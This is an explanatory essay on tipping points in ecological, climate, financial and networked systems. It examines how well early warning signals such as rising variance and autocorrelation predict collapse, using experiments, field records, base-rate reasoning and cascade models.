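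An observer may be able to detect it without disturbing the system, because small random shocks arrive all the time. Suppose these shocks add variance at a rate of s² per unit of time. Recovery shrinks u at the rate r, so it shrinks u² at the rate 2r. The two effects balance when s² equals 2r times the variance, which gives

variance = s² / (2r).

Each reading also starts to resemble the one before it. A fraction exp(−rT) of any deviation remains after a time T, so the correlation between readings taken T apart, called the autocorrelation, is exp(−rT). The table uses T = 0.5 and gives the variance as a multiple of its value at m = 1.

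| m | Recovery rate r | Time to recover halfway | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.73 | 5 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 3.47 | 10 | 0.90 |

When m falls from 1 to 0.04, the recovery rate falls from 2 to 0.4, variance rises fivefold, and autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.82. Rising variance and rising autocorrelation are the two most common early warning signals.

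Variance and autocorrelation both depend on r, so they should rise together. If the shocks only became stronger, because of stormier weather for example, variance could also rise fivefold, but autocorrelation would stay at 0.37. A rise in variance alone is therefore probably due to stronger shocks.

The model also predicts how the recovery rate declines. Because r² = 4m, the square of the recovery rate should fall linearly as m falls, reaching zero at the threshold. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026), a critical review of these methods in climate science, describes a different kind of threshold (a subcritical Hopf bifurcation) for which the recovery rate itself falls linearly. Good enough measurements could distinguish the two kinds of threshold, but few field records are that good.

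### What the formulas assume

The formulas for variance and autocorrelation assume that conditions change slowly, that the shocks are small and that one variable dominates.

"Slowly" means that m barely changes in the time the system takes to recover. That time grows without limit near the threshold, so the assumption always fails eventually if conditions worsen at a steady pace. Lohmann simulated a fold in which m fell from 1 to −1 over 15 units of time, with weak random shocks. Across 10,000 runs, autocorrelation rose towards 1 and variance rose sharply just before the system tipped, but m had passed zero long before then. An observer would have only one record, and would have to remove its trend and estimate the statistics from short stretches of it. When Lohmann did this, variability rose far less.

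The assumption of small shocks can also fail near the threshold. Suppose s is 0.2. At m = 1, the standard deviation of x is 0.1 and the unstable state is 2 away, or twenty standard deviations. At m = 0.04, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the unstable state is only 0.4 away, or less than two standard deviations. A fairly ordinary run of shocks in that direction could then push the system past the unstable state while m is still positive.

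A real system has many variables, and near a fold only one of them, or one combination of them, slows down markedly. The others may show no sign of slowing until the threshold is very close. According to Lohmann, even an obvious summary of the system's state can behave this way, such as the strength of the Atlantic circulation in several climate models. Detecting the slowdown therefore requires knowing which variable or combination to measure.

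### Sudden shifts by other routes

A system with two stable states can also shift between them without reaching a fold. *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems* illustrates this with stability landscapes, where the system is a ball in a valley. At a fold, the valley flattens until it no longer holds the ball. In noise-induced tipping, random shocks knock the ball out of an unchanged valley. In rate-induced tipping, the valley moves too fast for the ball to stay in it.

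Noise-induced tipping gives no warning of the kind described above. Suppose m stays at 0.25, so the recovery rate stays at 1 and neither variance nor autocorrelation should rise. Then an unusual series of shocks pushes x from 0.5 to below −0.5, and the system collapses. The record from the month before would look like that from any other month. Slow recovery might still have shown that this system was more fragile than a similar one nearby, but not that its collapse was getting closer.

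Rate-induced tipping is less intuitive. Consider a tree species that could live at any height on a mountain, provided the temperature suits it, but can spread uphill only so fast. In the equation, let the resting place depend on a second condition, a:

dx/dt = m − (x − a)²

The stable state is now at a + √m. If a stays fixed, the system is equally safe at any value of a and recovers at the rate 2√m. But the right side of the equation is never larger than m, so x cannot climb faster than m. With m = 1, the system can follow an a that rises at a speed of 0.5. If a rises at 1.2, x lags further and further behind, and if this goes on long enough, x ends up below the unstable state and the system collapses.

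Whether there is a warning depends on how the change begins. If a suddenly starts to rise at a speed of 1.2, earlier records show no warning, because the recovery rate was constant until then. If the speed increases gradually from zero, x recovers more and more slowly as it falls behind. Lohmann is uncertain whether the usual signals work in such cases.

*Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (Panahi, Do and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this could happen in larger systems. It simulated ten communities of plants and pollinators, each with between 22 and 95 species, using field data on which species interact. For each community, the researchers took 100,000 starting points from which every species survived under the original conditions, then raised the pollinators' death rate at various speeds and counted how often the community died out. In all ten, faster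 change made the community die out more often, up to a maximum that ranged from roughly 7% of starting points for a community in South Africa to 88% for one in Argentina.

Panahi and colleagues conclude that even slow change can cause collapse, and that only a rate of practically zero avoids it. That seems too strong, given the formula they fitted to their own results:

probability of collapse = B × exp(−C × total change / speed)

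For the Argentine network, B is 0.88, C is 0.12 and the total change in the death rate is 0.18. The formula gives a 71% chance of collapse at a speed of 0.1, about 10% at 0.01, and about 1 in 55,000 at 0.002. The last speed is slow but not zero, and the whole change takes 90 units of time. Many of the starting points were also far from the stable state, so the results describe communities already disturbed when the change began.

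### What the model forbids

The natural alternative to the fold model is a steep response with only one stable population size at each temperature. The fish decline sharply when the water warms past a narrow range, and they return when it cools again. The two models can look identical during the decline, but their other predictions differ.

The fold model requires a second stable state. An experimenter can look for it by starting copies of the system at many levels under the same conditions. If they all end up at the same level, there is no fold in that range of conditions.

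The model also requires hysteresis. If conditions worsen past the supposed threshold and then slowly improve, and the system retraces its path, the model is wrong about that system. The improvement has to be slow because any system that lags behind its conditions takes different paths down and up, even if it has only one stable state.

If the three assumptions hold, recovery must slow down before the shift. A system that recovers just as quickly until it shifts did not pass through a fold.

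The failure of this last prediction is the easiest to explain away. When a shift arrives without any slowing beforehand, a defender can say that it must have been noise-induced or rate-induced. That may be true, but a defender who decides this only afterwards has a theory that fits every outcome. Both explanations can be tested. A noise-induced shift needs shocks large enough to push the system past the unstable state, and a rate-induced shift should not occur when the same change happens slowly. A defender should therefore be able to point to the shocks, or to a case where the change was slower and caused no shift.

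It is also a mistake to reason backwards from slowing to a fold. Take a population that grows according to

dx/dt = gx − x²

where g is the growth rate when the population is small. Its stable level is g, and the same algebra as before shows that it also recovers at the rate g. When g falls from 1 to 0.2, recovery becomes five times slower and, if the shocks stay the same, variance rises fivefold. Yet nothing tips. The population shrinks smoothly towards zero as g does, and any survivors multiply again as soon as g rises. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* describes slowing down as a mathematical result for a broad class of tipping points, and this example shows that it also occurs where there is no sudden collapse to warn of. Slowing can therefore favor a fold over the claim that nothing is changing, while doing little to favor it over a gradual decline.

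### Tests in flasks and in a lake

The most complete test of the model used budding yeast. In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) wanted a living system in which they could find the fold directly. They thought earlier experiments had not done this. One with water fleas had probably crossed the gradual kind of threshold.

Yeast cells break down table sugar before they absorb it, and some of the resulting sugars drift away, so each cell benefits from sugar that its neighbors have digested. Growth per cell was about 40% faster at medium densities than at low ones. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each population, such as 1 cell in 750, into fresh sugar solution. This had the same effect as killing the rest, so a higher dilution factor meant a harsher environment.

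Dai and colleagues first looked for the second stable state by starting populations at many different densities. At dilution factors from 500 to 1,600, dense populations settled at a steady level and sparse ones died out under identical conditions. Of the populations that started near the dividing density, some survived and others did not. After repeating this at eight dilution factors, they could plot both the stable and the unstable state, and the two approached each other as the model predicts. When exposed to salt for one day, populations recovered at low dilution factors but died out at higher ones, where the gap between the two states was smaller.

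To look for slowing, the researchers tracked at least 46 populations at each dilution factor for five days. As the threshold approached, the standard deviation of population density more than doubled, so the variance more than quadrupled. The autocorrelation time, which is 1/r in the model, rose from less than two days to more than a week. With steady shocks, variance should rise by the same factor as the autocorrelation time, and these figures are roughly compatible with that. Variability started to rise noticeably at a dilution factor of around 1,000, well before the threshold. The lopsidedness of the fluctuations, a third proposed signal, showed no systematic change.

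This is strong evidence that the yeast had a fold, because the experiment could have failed at several points and didn't. It is weaker evidence that a warning would be useful elsewhere. The researchers compared dozens of copies held at different fixed conditions, whereas a fishery manager has one stock in changing conditions. Even in the laboratory, the threshold is hard to locate. *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions*, which reanalyzes the same data, uses a critical dilution factor of 1,600. A later yeast experiment, *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, found that populations survived at a dilution factor of 1,400 and went extinct at 1,600, and used a fitted model to estimate a threshold of about 1,505. It explains that near the threshold, noise obscures the signal and populations settle so slowly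 that researchers must watch them for longer to tell whether they are stable.

Cyanobacteria, microbes that live on light, provided a second test. Too much light damages them, but a dense population shades itself. If the population thins, more light reaches each cell and does more damage, which thins the population further. In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012) exposed a laboratory population to stronger and stronger light and measured how it recovered from small disturbances. Recovery slowed over a wide range of light levels, and autocorrelation rose. But they also found that randomness prevented them from predicting when the population would collapse. They suggest using these signals to rank systems from resilient to fragile instead. Dai and colleagues objected that the experiment had not determined the tipping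 point directly.

Another experiment with cyanobacteria, *Data from hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*, tested recovery. When the light became weaker again, the population recovered late, as hysteresis requires. But the cells also adapted to strong light during the experiment, and the population left its predicted path and avoided extinction. The fold equation does not allow for this, because it assumes that the rules stay the same while the conditions change. Living things can break that assumption, presumably including people when a warning leads them to change how they run a bank or a power grid.

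*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes the largest of these tests, which used a whole lake. The lake was full of small fish that eat plankton and had only 39 adult largemouth bass, a predator. The researchers added 12 bass in 2008 and 30 more in 2009, and left a nearby lake, where bass already dominated, as a comparison. The new bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,280 young bass. Trap catches of the small fish became patchier, probably because the fish were bunching together against predators. Their numbers also fell. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar amounts of small fish, plankton and chlorophyll, a green pigment that indicates how much algae is in the water.

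Floating sensors measured chlorophyll every five minutes. In the lake with added bass, the variance in chlorophyll was high for most of 2009 and early 2010, and the recovery rate was close to zero for several weeks in both summers. These signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. The comparison lake, which had the same weather, showed no similar pattern.

So the signals can appear outdoors, in a system with many species. But the researchers knew a change was coming because they were causing it, and they designed the experiment to make detection as easy as possible. They altered only one lake and compared it with one other. The signs also appeared while the change was already under way, so a warning a year before its completion might have been too late to stop it. Carpenter and colleagues say they don't know the shift's mechanism and didn't test whether it could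 have been reversed. A fold would explain their results, but so would several other nonlinear changes.

| | Second stable state | Hysteresis | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | Found by varying the starting density | Implied by the two states; no slow reversal reported | Found |
| Cyanobacteria | Found in the later experiment | Found, though the cells adapted | Found |
| Whole lake | Not tested | Not tested | Found |

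### The threshold has to exist first

The fold is generic only among systems that have a threshold at which a stable state meets an unstable one. Close to that threshold, such a system will almost certainly behave like the equation. The mathematics does not establish whether a particular fishery or banking system has such a threshold, or where it is. Jeff Gore, who led the yeast research, told MIT News that the model is a reasonable explanation for sudden changes in the wild, but that "it's very hard to prove that this is happening" there.

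Even real slowing down doesn't show what will follow it. The equation allows only one kind of collapse, but a large system may have several other states it could move to. In simulations that Lohmann describes, the Greenland ice sheet can lose its northern part, its southern part or everything, and stay that way. Slowing could precede any of these, or a minor rearrangement. Researchers need a detailed model of the ice sheet to find out which, and Lohmann calls this a catch-22 because the signals had been attractive for seeming to make such a model unnecessary.

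He would still use the signals as one of several lines of evidence. Researchers would first identify the feedback that could drive a collapse, then use realistic models to work out which measurement should slow down, and only then look for that slowing. This order makes it harder to choose a favorable signal after seeing the data. Someone who says the banking system is near a tipping point would likewise need evidence of the feedback and of the second stable state. The fold equation can't provide that evidence because it assumes both.

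## How often early warning signals are right

Rising variance and autocorrelation should appear before a fold bifurcation, and they did in yeast. But a fishery manager or bank supervisor sees these signals without knowing what will happen next, and wants to know how often a collapse follows.

In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) divide this problem into three questions: whether the system can tip in a way that should produce a signal, whether anyone can detect the signal in existing records, and whether the signal distinguishes systems that will collapse from those that won't. Even when the first two answers are yes, the third can be no, because the signal may be just as common in systems that survive.

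### Ten beehives

Proverbio and colleagues asked these questions about honeybee colonies, which can collapse within a year or two when the mite *Varroa destructor* infests them. Bees keep their hive near 35°C in summer, so other researchers had suggested that temperature readings might reveal a colony in trouble.

The answer to the first question was a qualified yes. In three published models, a bee colony dies out once foragers die faster than a critical rate. As the death rate rises to this threshold, the colony's stable size shrinks smoothly to zero, like the population in the earlier example that dwindles without tipping, so the threshold is not a fold. Recovery still slows near such a threshold, so a signal should exist. The health of a single bee might have a true fold, but measuring it reliably requires killing the bee.

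To answer the second question, the researchers simulated a colony at ten death rates and checked whether variance and autocorrelation rose from the lowest rate to the highest. The trends became statistically significant only when the record at each death rate was about 1,600 days long, or more than four years. With one year of data, they found no lasting significant trend, even with ten readings a day. Extra readings help little when each one is nearly the same as the last. If a disturbance takes two weeks to fade to about a third of its size, a year contains only about 26 independent fluctuations, and a variance estimated from so few is typically off by more than a quarter.

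To answer the third question, the researchers used records from ten real hives in northern Italy, where sensors had measured the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November 2018. Beekeepers had treated five colonies against mites and left another five, 4 kilometers away, untreated. All five treated colonies survived, while four of the five untreated, infested colonies collapsed.

The researchers measured how steadily each indicator rose over time (or fell, for mean temperature) and scored the result by its area under the curve (AUC). AUC is roughly the chance that a hive that later collapses shows a stronger signal than one that survives. A perfect indicator scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the signal is usually stronger in the survivors.

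| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Mean temperature did best, and using it requires no theory of tipping points. But Proverbio and colleagues warn against relying on these scores because there were only ten hives. If each hive had a single score and the scores were pure noise, the AUC for four collapsing and six surviving hives would still fall between 0.3 and 0.7 about two times in three, and every number in the table is in that range. The experiment is therefore good evidence that none of these indicators is nearly perfect, but it can't show that variance is useless or that mean temperature is better.

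The alerts also performed poorly. For mean temperature, the researchers picked the threshold that best separated the hives that collapsed from those that survived, and counted an alert when the trend stayed above it for at least five days. With the 20-minute readings, all ten hives set off an alert, including the six that survived. With daily averages, all six survivors set off an alert, but only two of the four hives that collapsed did. Healthy hives also cool in autumn, and their alerts tended to come closer to the autumn drop in temperature, so the timing of an alert may carry some information.

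Temperature was also a poor substitute for the number of bees. In some hives it stayed steady while the colony shrank, and in others it fell while the colony held steady or grew. Some jumps in the indicators coincided with people handling the sensors. Because every colony that died was infested with mites, even an indicator that separated the two groups perfectly might have been detecting the mites rather than an approaching collapse.

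### Lakes and long records

Lakes should be a fairer test, since ecologists have watched some of them for decades and understand how they can shift. In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016) chose five lakes in Europe and the United States that had undergone sudden, lasting changes. They took 16 records of measures such as algae levels or water clarity, each ending just before a shift, and checked four indicators in each record: autocorrelation, variability, lopsidedness, and the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations.

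At least one of the four indicators gave the expected signal in 14 of the 16 records, sometimes years ahead. If a coin toss had decided whether each indicator rose or fell, at least one would have given the expected signal in about 15 records. Of the 64 trends, 36 went the right way, against 32 expected by chance. Variability and autocorrelation rose together, as the theory requires, in 5 records, against 4 expected by chance. These comparisons are rough because the four indicators are not independent.

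Gsell and colleagues also compared each trend with trends in simulated records that had similar fluctuations but no approaching shift. Only 3 of the 64 trends stood out in more than half of these comparisons. The researchers had no comparable lakes that hadn't shifted, so they couldn't measure how often the indicators would give false alarms in such lakes.

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) included such cases in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. They collected plankton records from nine lakes, treated the plant-like and animal plankton in each lake as separate communities, and first asked which of the 18 communities had tipped. To qualify, a community had to change abruptly both over time and in response to a small change in its environment, spend its time in two distinct states, and show some sign of hysteresis. Four communities qualified. Some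 well-known shifts did not, and the two kinds of plankton in the same lake could behave differently. O'Brien and colleagues call these classifications a best guess, since only experiments or detailed models could confirm them.

This gave them 44 records from communities that were about to tip and 242 from communities that weren't. They prepared the data in whichever way gave the indicators the best chance of working in the lakes that tipped. The best group of methods, which combined several species and added new data as it arrived, classified an estimated 59% of records correctly with monthly data and 71% with yearly data. Both uncertainty ranges included 50%. One older method, which tracks a single species through a moving window, classified 29% correctly with yearly data.

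Even 71% is less impressive than it seems, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 242 of the 286 records, or 85%. A useful detector must do well both on records where a shift is coming and on records where none is. In yearly data, the indicator with the best overall balance caught an estimated 70% of the coming shifts, but it also raised an alarm in 48% of the records where no shift was coming. An alarm therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, which makes it weak evidence of a coming shift.

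Managers want early warnings because restoring a system after a sudden change can be difficult even with intensive effort, as Allen and Birge (2015) explained in *Early warning indicators in aquatic ecosystems*, their introduction to a study by Sarah Burthe and her colleagues. The study looked beyond lakes and well-known shifts, testing the signals on 126 long-term records of 55 kinds of organisms in seas and fresh water. It counted correct warnings, missed changes and false alarms. About one case in ten was a correct warning, and around half were false alarms. Many of the changes counted may not have been tipping points, so the result is better evidence about using the signals everywhere than about whether they precede a fold.

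### How common are thresholds?

If few ecosystems have tipping points, even a perfect detector would rarely find one. In 2020, Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues pooled more than 4,600 measured effects of environmental change on natural communities to look for thresholds, and rarely found any. Stronger pressure usually had larger and more variable effects, without a clear point at which the response jumped. O'Brien and colleagues cite this kind of evidence as a reason to doubt that tipping points are common in ecology.

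But pooled data can hide thresholds. Suppose ten lakes each turn murky suddenly, but at different levels of pollution. Their average clarity declines in small steps, which with some noise look like a smooth slope. Many ecological experiments also compare only one level of pressure with none, and end before a slow collapse could develop. Hillebrand's result is good evidence against a common threshold that a manager could apply everywhere, but much weaker evidence that a particular lake has no threshold.

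### Market crashes

Financial markets have longer and more frequent records than any lake. In 2016 Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues studied major crashes over the previous century in three US and two European stock indexes. Variance rose strongly before the crashes, but autocorrelation did not show the slowing that a fold requires. This pattern suggests stronger shocks, and the team concluded that the crashes were probably caused by noise rather than by an approaching tipping point.

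In 2019, Cees Diks and colleagues found evidence of slowing before the crash of October 1987, but mixed results for the Asian crisis of 1997, the end of the dot-com boom in 2000 and the crisis of 2008. One clear case out of four is hard to interpret, particularly when researchers can choose the price series and the length of the window they examine.

Rising variance could be a useful warning of a crash even if markets have no tipping point. But markets also become turbulent before recoveries, and sometimes when no major change follows, and Guttal and colleagues acknowledged that the signal might give false alarms. An investigator would have to count every comparable rise in variance, including those that no crash followed, to measure how useful the signal is.

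### The prosecutor's fallacy

Many researchers have tested warning signals by looking back at systems known to have collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows why this can mislead. The fallacy is named after a mistake made in criminal trials. In *People v. Collins*, a 1968 California case, the prosecution argued that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The lower courts convicted a man who matched, but the state supreme court reversed the conviction. The argument was flawed because in a city of millions, several innocent people might also match, so a person who matches could easily be innocent even though any one innocent person is unlikely to match.

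The same confusion arises when someone shows that most collapses had a warning signal and concludes that most warning signals precede a collapse. Proverbio and colleagues make this point with Bayes' theorem. By that rule, the share of signals that precede a collapse also depends on how common collapses are and how often the signal appears without one, and we can't learn either from a collection of past collapses.

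Boettiger and Hastings also found that choosing only systems that collapsed can create the signal. They simulated populations that die out if they fall below a threshold, and kept conditions constant so that the system never moved closer to a tipping point. Eventually, a rare series of chance events pushed some populations below the threshold. The researchers took 266 of these collapses, cut each record off before the population crossed the threshold, and calculated the usual indicators. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before the collapses, more than in otherwise identical populations that survived.

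Autocorrelation and variance can rise even when a population's ability to recover has not changed. A population pulled back toward its stable level can escape only through a quick series of steps in the same direction. During that escape, each reading resembles the one before, which raises autocorrelation, and the readings lie far from the usual level, which raises variance.

These populations did collapse, as the signal predicted, but Boettiger and Hastings argue that most populations in the same position at the time of the forecast would have returned to normal. An observer who treated every such excursion as a warning would mostly be wrong. Fitting a model of an approaching fold may partly solve this problem. When they fitted one to the same 266 records, it did not falsely detect a fold in any of them, because the model requires a more specific pattern than a rise in variance. They caution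 that this method isn't immune to the fallacy either.

The safest remedy is to decide which systems to watch before knowing what will happen to them. The yeast experiment did this by following many populations under each set of conditions. Historical cases are harder to use. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review of the field, describes a lake whose sediments recorded "flickering" between clear and murky conditions years before it turned murky for good, and calls this a robust warning. The flickering may well have been a real sign of two competing states, but to find out how reliably it predicts a lasting change, researchers would also have to examine the sediments of lakes that stayed clear.

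### What an alarm is worth

Even an indicator with a respectable record gives mostly false alarms when collapses are rare. Suppose 5% of a group of lakes will collapse in the next ten years, and an indicator catches 70% of these but also gives a false alarm in 30% of the lakes that survive. These figures are invented, but the best-balanced indicator in the lake study also caught about 70% of collapses, and its false-alarm rate was higher than 30%. Among 1,000 lakes, the indicator would correctly flag 35 of the 50 that collapse and wrongly flag 285 of the 950 that survive, so about 89% of its alarms would be false.

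| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will collapse | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Will survive | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

Of the 320 alarms, only 35 are right, or about 11%. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or about 2.3, so it still raises the estimated chance of collapse from 5% to 11%, while no alarm lowers it to about 2%. But someone who hears that the indicator "catches 70% of collapses" may easily think an alarm means a 70% chance of collapse.

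How often an alarm is right depends mostly on the base rate, which is the share of comparable systems that collapse, regardless of any warning. If half the lakes were going to collapse, the same indicator would be right in 70% of its alarms. Experiments often have a mix like this because researchers deliberately push some systems toward collapse. At a base rate of 5%, an indicator that still caught 70% of collapses would have to give false alarms for less than 4% of surviving lakes for at least half its alarms to be right.

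Whether an 11% chance of collapse justifies action depends on the costs. A treatment that always prevents the collapse is worth paying for if it costs less than the chance of collapse times the damage. The alarm therefore changes the decision only for treatments that cost between about 2% and 11% of the damage. Cheaper treatments are worth applying to every lake, with or without an alarm, and more expensive ones are not worth applying to any. This is why Proverbio and colleagues think an imperfect alert could still help a beekeeper, who can inspect or treat a hive cheaply if the alert comes a month early. Closing a fishery or shutting down a bank on the same evidence would be harder to defend.

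Using several indicators together can help or hurt, depending on how many must signal before an observer counts it as a warning. *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts*, which tested methods on monitoring data from the central Baltic Sea, reports clear signals from some and weak or no signals from others, and recommends using several. Suppose four independent indicators each caught 70% of collapses and had a 30% false-alarm rate. At least one would give a false alarm in 76% of the systems that survived. Requiring all four to signal would cut false alarms to less than 1%, but would catch only 24% of collapses. Combining real indicators is less useful than this suggests because researchers usually calculate them from the same record, so one odd stretch of data can set off several at once. An observer also has to choose the rule before seeing which indicators have risen.

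### Machine learning and networks

Machine-learning detectors look for patterns that a simple trend in variance might miss. In the best-known success, Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated tipping points and reported in 2021 that it outperformed variance and autocorrelation on several simulated and real transitions. O'Brien and colleagues caution that researchers have tested newer methods mostly on simulations, along with a few hand-picked real transitions.

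They therefore tried another detector, EWSNet, on their lakes. The results depended heavily on whether its developers had rescaled its training data. The last column below is the likelihood ratio of an alarm, calculated from the other two columns.

| Version of EWSNet | Coming shifts caught | False alarms where no shift came | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rescaled, monthly data | 92% | 80% | 1.15 |
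| Not rescaled, yearly data | 88% | 94% | 0.94 |
| Rescaled, monthly data | 12% | 23% | 0.52 |
| Rescaled, yearly data | 8% | 3% | 2.7 |

The first version caught nearly every shift because it gave an alarm almost all the time. The last version's alarms were the most informative, but it missed 92% of shifts and gave so few alarms that its ratio is very uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues did not adjust the detector, although its developers recommend adjusting it to data from similar systems. Their test is therefore a fair check of whether the detector works on any system without adjustment, but it doesn't show how well a tailored detector could do. O'Brien and colleagues also ask whether someone who already has a model good enough to tailor the detector would learn anything more from using it.

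Another approach compares many parts of a system at one moment, so it doesn't need a long record. This could suit a banking network, where a regulator sees many banks at once. The usual versions are unreliable because the parts differ even when the system is healthy. For example, a large bank will look different from a small one whether or not a crisis is near. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (Bandara, Yu and Masuda, 2026) compares each part with its own normal state before measuring the variance across the network.

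They tested this on simulations of 40 networks under ten conditions, covering species that depend on one another, epidemics, genes and a general model with two states. In eight of the ten conditions, their preferred signal steepened detectably before the tipping point in at least 85% of the networks. In the worst condition, it did so in 60%. It also kept most of its performance when they could observe only a fifth of the parts. These results are good, but they don't show how often the signal gives false alarms, because every simulated system was heading for a tipping point. The method also needs a baseline from when the system was far from its threshold, and a regulator who starts watching today may not know whether the system is already close to it.

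### Lohmann's catch-22

Lohmann describes a catch-22 in which warning signals turn out to need the detailed model they were meant to replace. The same problem arises when someone tries to show that a signal is real, as well as when they try to predict what a system will tip into.

Suppose a researcher finds rising variance in an ocean measurement. She has to show that the rise comes from the system recovering more slowly from disturbances, not from a change in the weather or in a natural cycle. If she can't, she may try other measurements, but each one adds to the risk of a false positive. If she tries 20 unrelated measurements, each with a 5% risk, she has a 64% chance of getting at least one false positive. She could instead check whether a realistic model shows the same signal, but her conclusion would then depend on a model, which she had hoped to avoid by starting with observations.

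A researcher who starts with a model can simulate a collapse, find which measurement slows down beforehand, and look for that slowing in real data. But the real system may slow down in a different variable, and the necessary measurements may not exist. If she can't show that the simulated signal comes from slowing, it may still be a useful statistical pattern, but the theory of slowing gives her no reason to prefer it to any other pattern that appears before the simulated collapse.

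This problem is particularly serious in climate science because nobody can check the method against earlier collapses caused by greenhouse gases, whereas forecasters of market crashes can study past crashes. Lohmann also reports that researchers who looked for rising variability in a simulated collapse of the Atlantic circulation found that it fell in about as many places as it rose. Reporting only the rises would make the evidence seem strong.

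The argument shows that a rise in variance is not enough by itself, but it can still be used as one of several lines of evidence, as Lohmann accepts. For example, the earlier indicator's alarm had a likelihood ratio of 2.3, which raised a 5% chance of collapse to 11%. If separate evidence of a dangerous feedback favors collapse by 5 to 1, and the two are independent, together they raise the chance to about 38%. That figure is too high if both depend on the same model of the feedback, because one error in the model could have produced both.

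## When connections spread failure, and when they do not

Tipping points are one reason to expect a sudden collapse. Another is that connected systems may fail together, as each failure causes others in a chain called a cascade. How far a cascade goes depends largely on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of failures that each failure directly causes. Epidemiologists use the same number for infections.

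### How far one failure spreads

Suppose R is 0.5. The first failure causes half a failure on average, that half causes a quarter, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the average total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

That comes to 2 failures when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. A small rise in R therefore matters much more when R is close to 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about a fifth of a failure to the average cascade, while going from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten.

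Cascades vary widely around these averages. Suppose R is 0.9 and the number of failures each one causes follows a Poisson distribution, as counts of independent accidents do. Then 41% of first failures cause nothing further, and almost two thirds of cascades stop at three failures or fewer. A few very large ones bring the average up to 10. An engineer who had seen five or six small cascades could easily conclude that failures barely spread in her system.

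When R is above 1, a cascade can reach a large share of the system, but it can also die out early by chance. With an R of 1.5 and the same kind of randomness, about 42% of cascades do. The others slow down once few parts that can fail are left, so R describes the start of a cascade better than its end. R can also change during a cascade, for example when operators disconnect a failing substation before it overloads the next one.

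Whether more connections mean a higher R depends on how the parts of a system react to each other's failures. People who warn that a system is "highly connected" usually assume that more connections raise R.

### When more links stop a cascade

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, the sociologist Duncan Watts (2002) showed that adding links to a network can first help failures spread and then stop them. In his model, each node fails once a certain fraction of its neighbors has failed, and it never recovers. If that fraction is 18% for every node, a node with five neighbors fails as soon as one of them does, because one is 20% of five. A node with six neighbors survives until a second one fails, because one is less than 17% of six. Watts calls a node vulnerable if a single failed neighbor is enough to make it fail.

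A single failure can set off a global cascade, meaning one that reaches a sizable share of even an enormous network, only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that runs through the whole network. For a network with random links, Watts derived this condition:

sum over all k of k(k − 1) × v(k) × p(k) > z

Here p(k) is the share of nodes with k neighbors, v(k) is the chance that such a node is vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbors. Dividing both sides by z turns the left side into a reproduction number. A failure that follows a random link reaches a node with k neighbors with probability k × p(k)/z, makes it fail with probability v(k), and then has k − 1 other links to follow. Global cascades become possible when the reproduction number exceeds 1.

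The table applies this condition to a network in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked and every node fails at 18%.

| Average number of neighbors | R after a single failure | Global cascade possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.79 | No |
| 2 | 1.71 | Yes |
| 3 | 1.94 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.33 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.91 | No |
| 8 | 0.34 | No |

With less than about one neighbor per node, the network is in fragments, so a failure can't spread far. Adding links joins the fragments and raises R to almost 2. Beyond about three neighbors per node, further links lower R, because losing one neighbor out of many isn't enough to make a node fail. Watts simulated networks of 10,000 nodes and found similar but not identical limits, since the condition is exact only for infinitely large networks.

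Large cascades are rare near both limits. Near the lower limit, cascade sizes follow a power law, so medium-sized cascades occur as well as small and large ones. Near the upper limit, almost every cascade is tiny, but occasionally one spreads to nearly the whole network. Watts saw one of these in 1,000 trials on a network of 1,000 nodes, and the failure that started it looked no different from the other 999. A long period without a large cascade in a dense network is therefore little evidence of either safety or danger.

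Diseases spread differently, because each infected neighbor adds a separate chance of infection and extra contacts never protect anyone. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) compares the two cases in a network where all nodes have similar numbers of neighbors. A disease spreads widely if the ratio of its transmission rate to its recovery rate is above 1 divided by the average number of neighbors. In Watts's model, failures spread widely only if the failure threshold is below that same value. Doubling the average number of neighbors halves the value, so a disease can spread widely at a lower transmission rate, but failures need a lower threshold to do so.

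Lending to more banks makes a bank more "highly connected", but it can make the bank either safer or more likely to fail. Suppose a bank has capital of 10, has lent 60 to other banks, and recovers nothing from a borrower that defaults. If it lent 15 to each of four banks, a single default would ruin it. If it lent 6 to each of ten banks, it would take two defaults, though a recession could still cause both at once. But if the bank keeps its loans at 15 each and adds borrowers, each new borrower is another bank whose default could ruin it.

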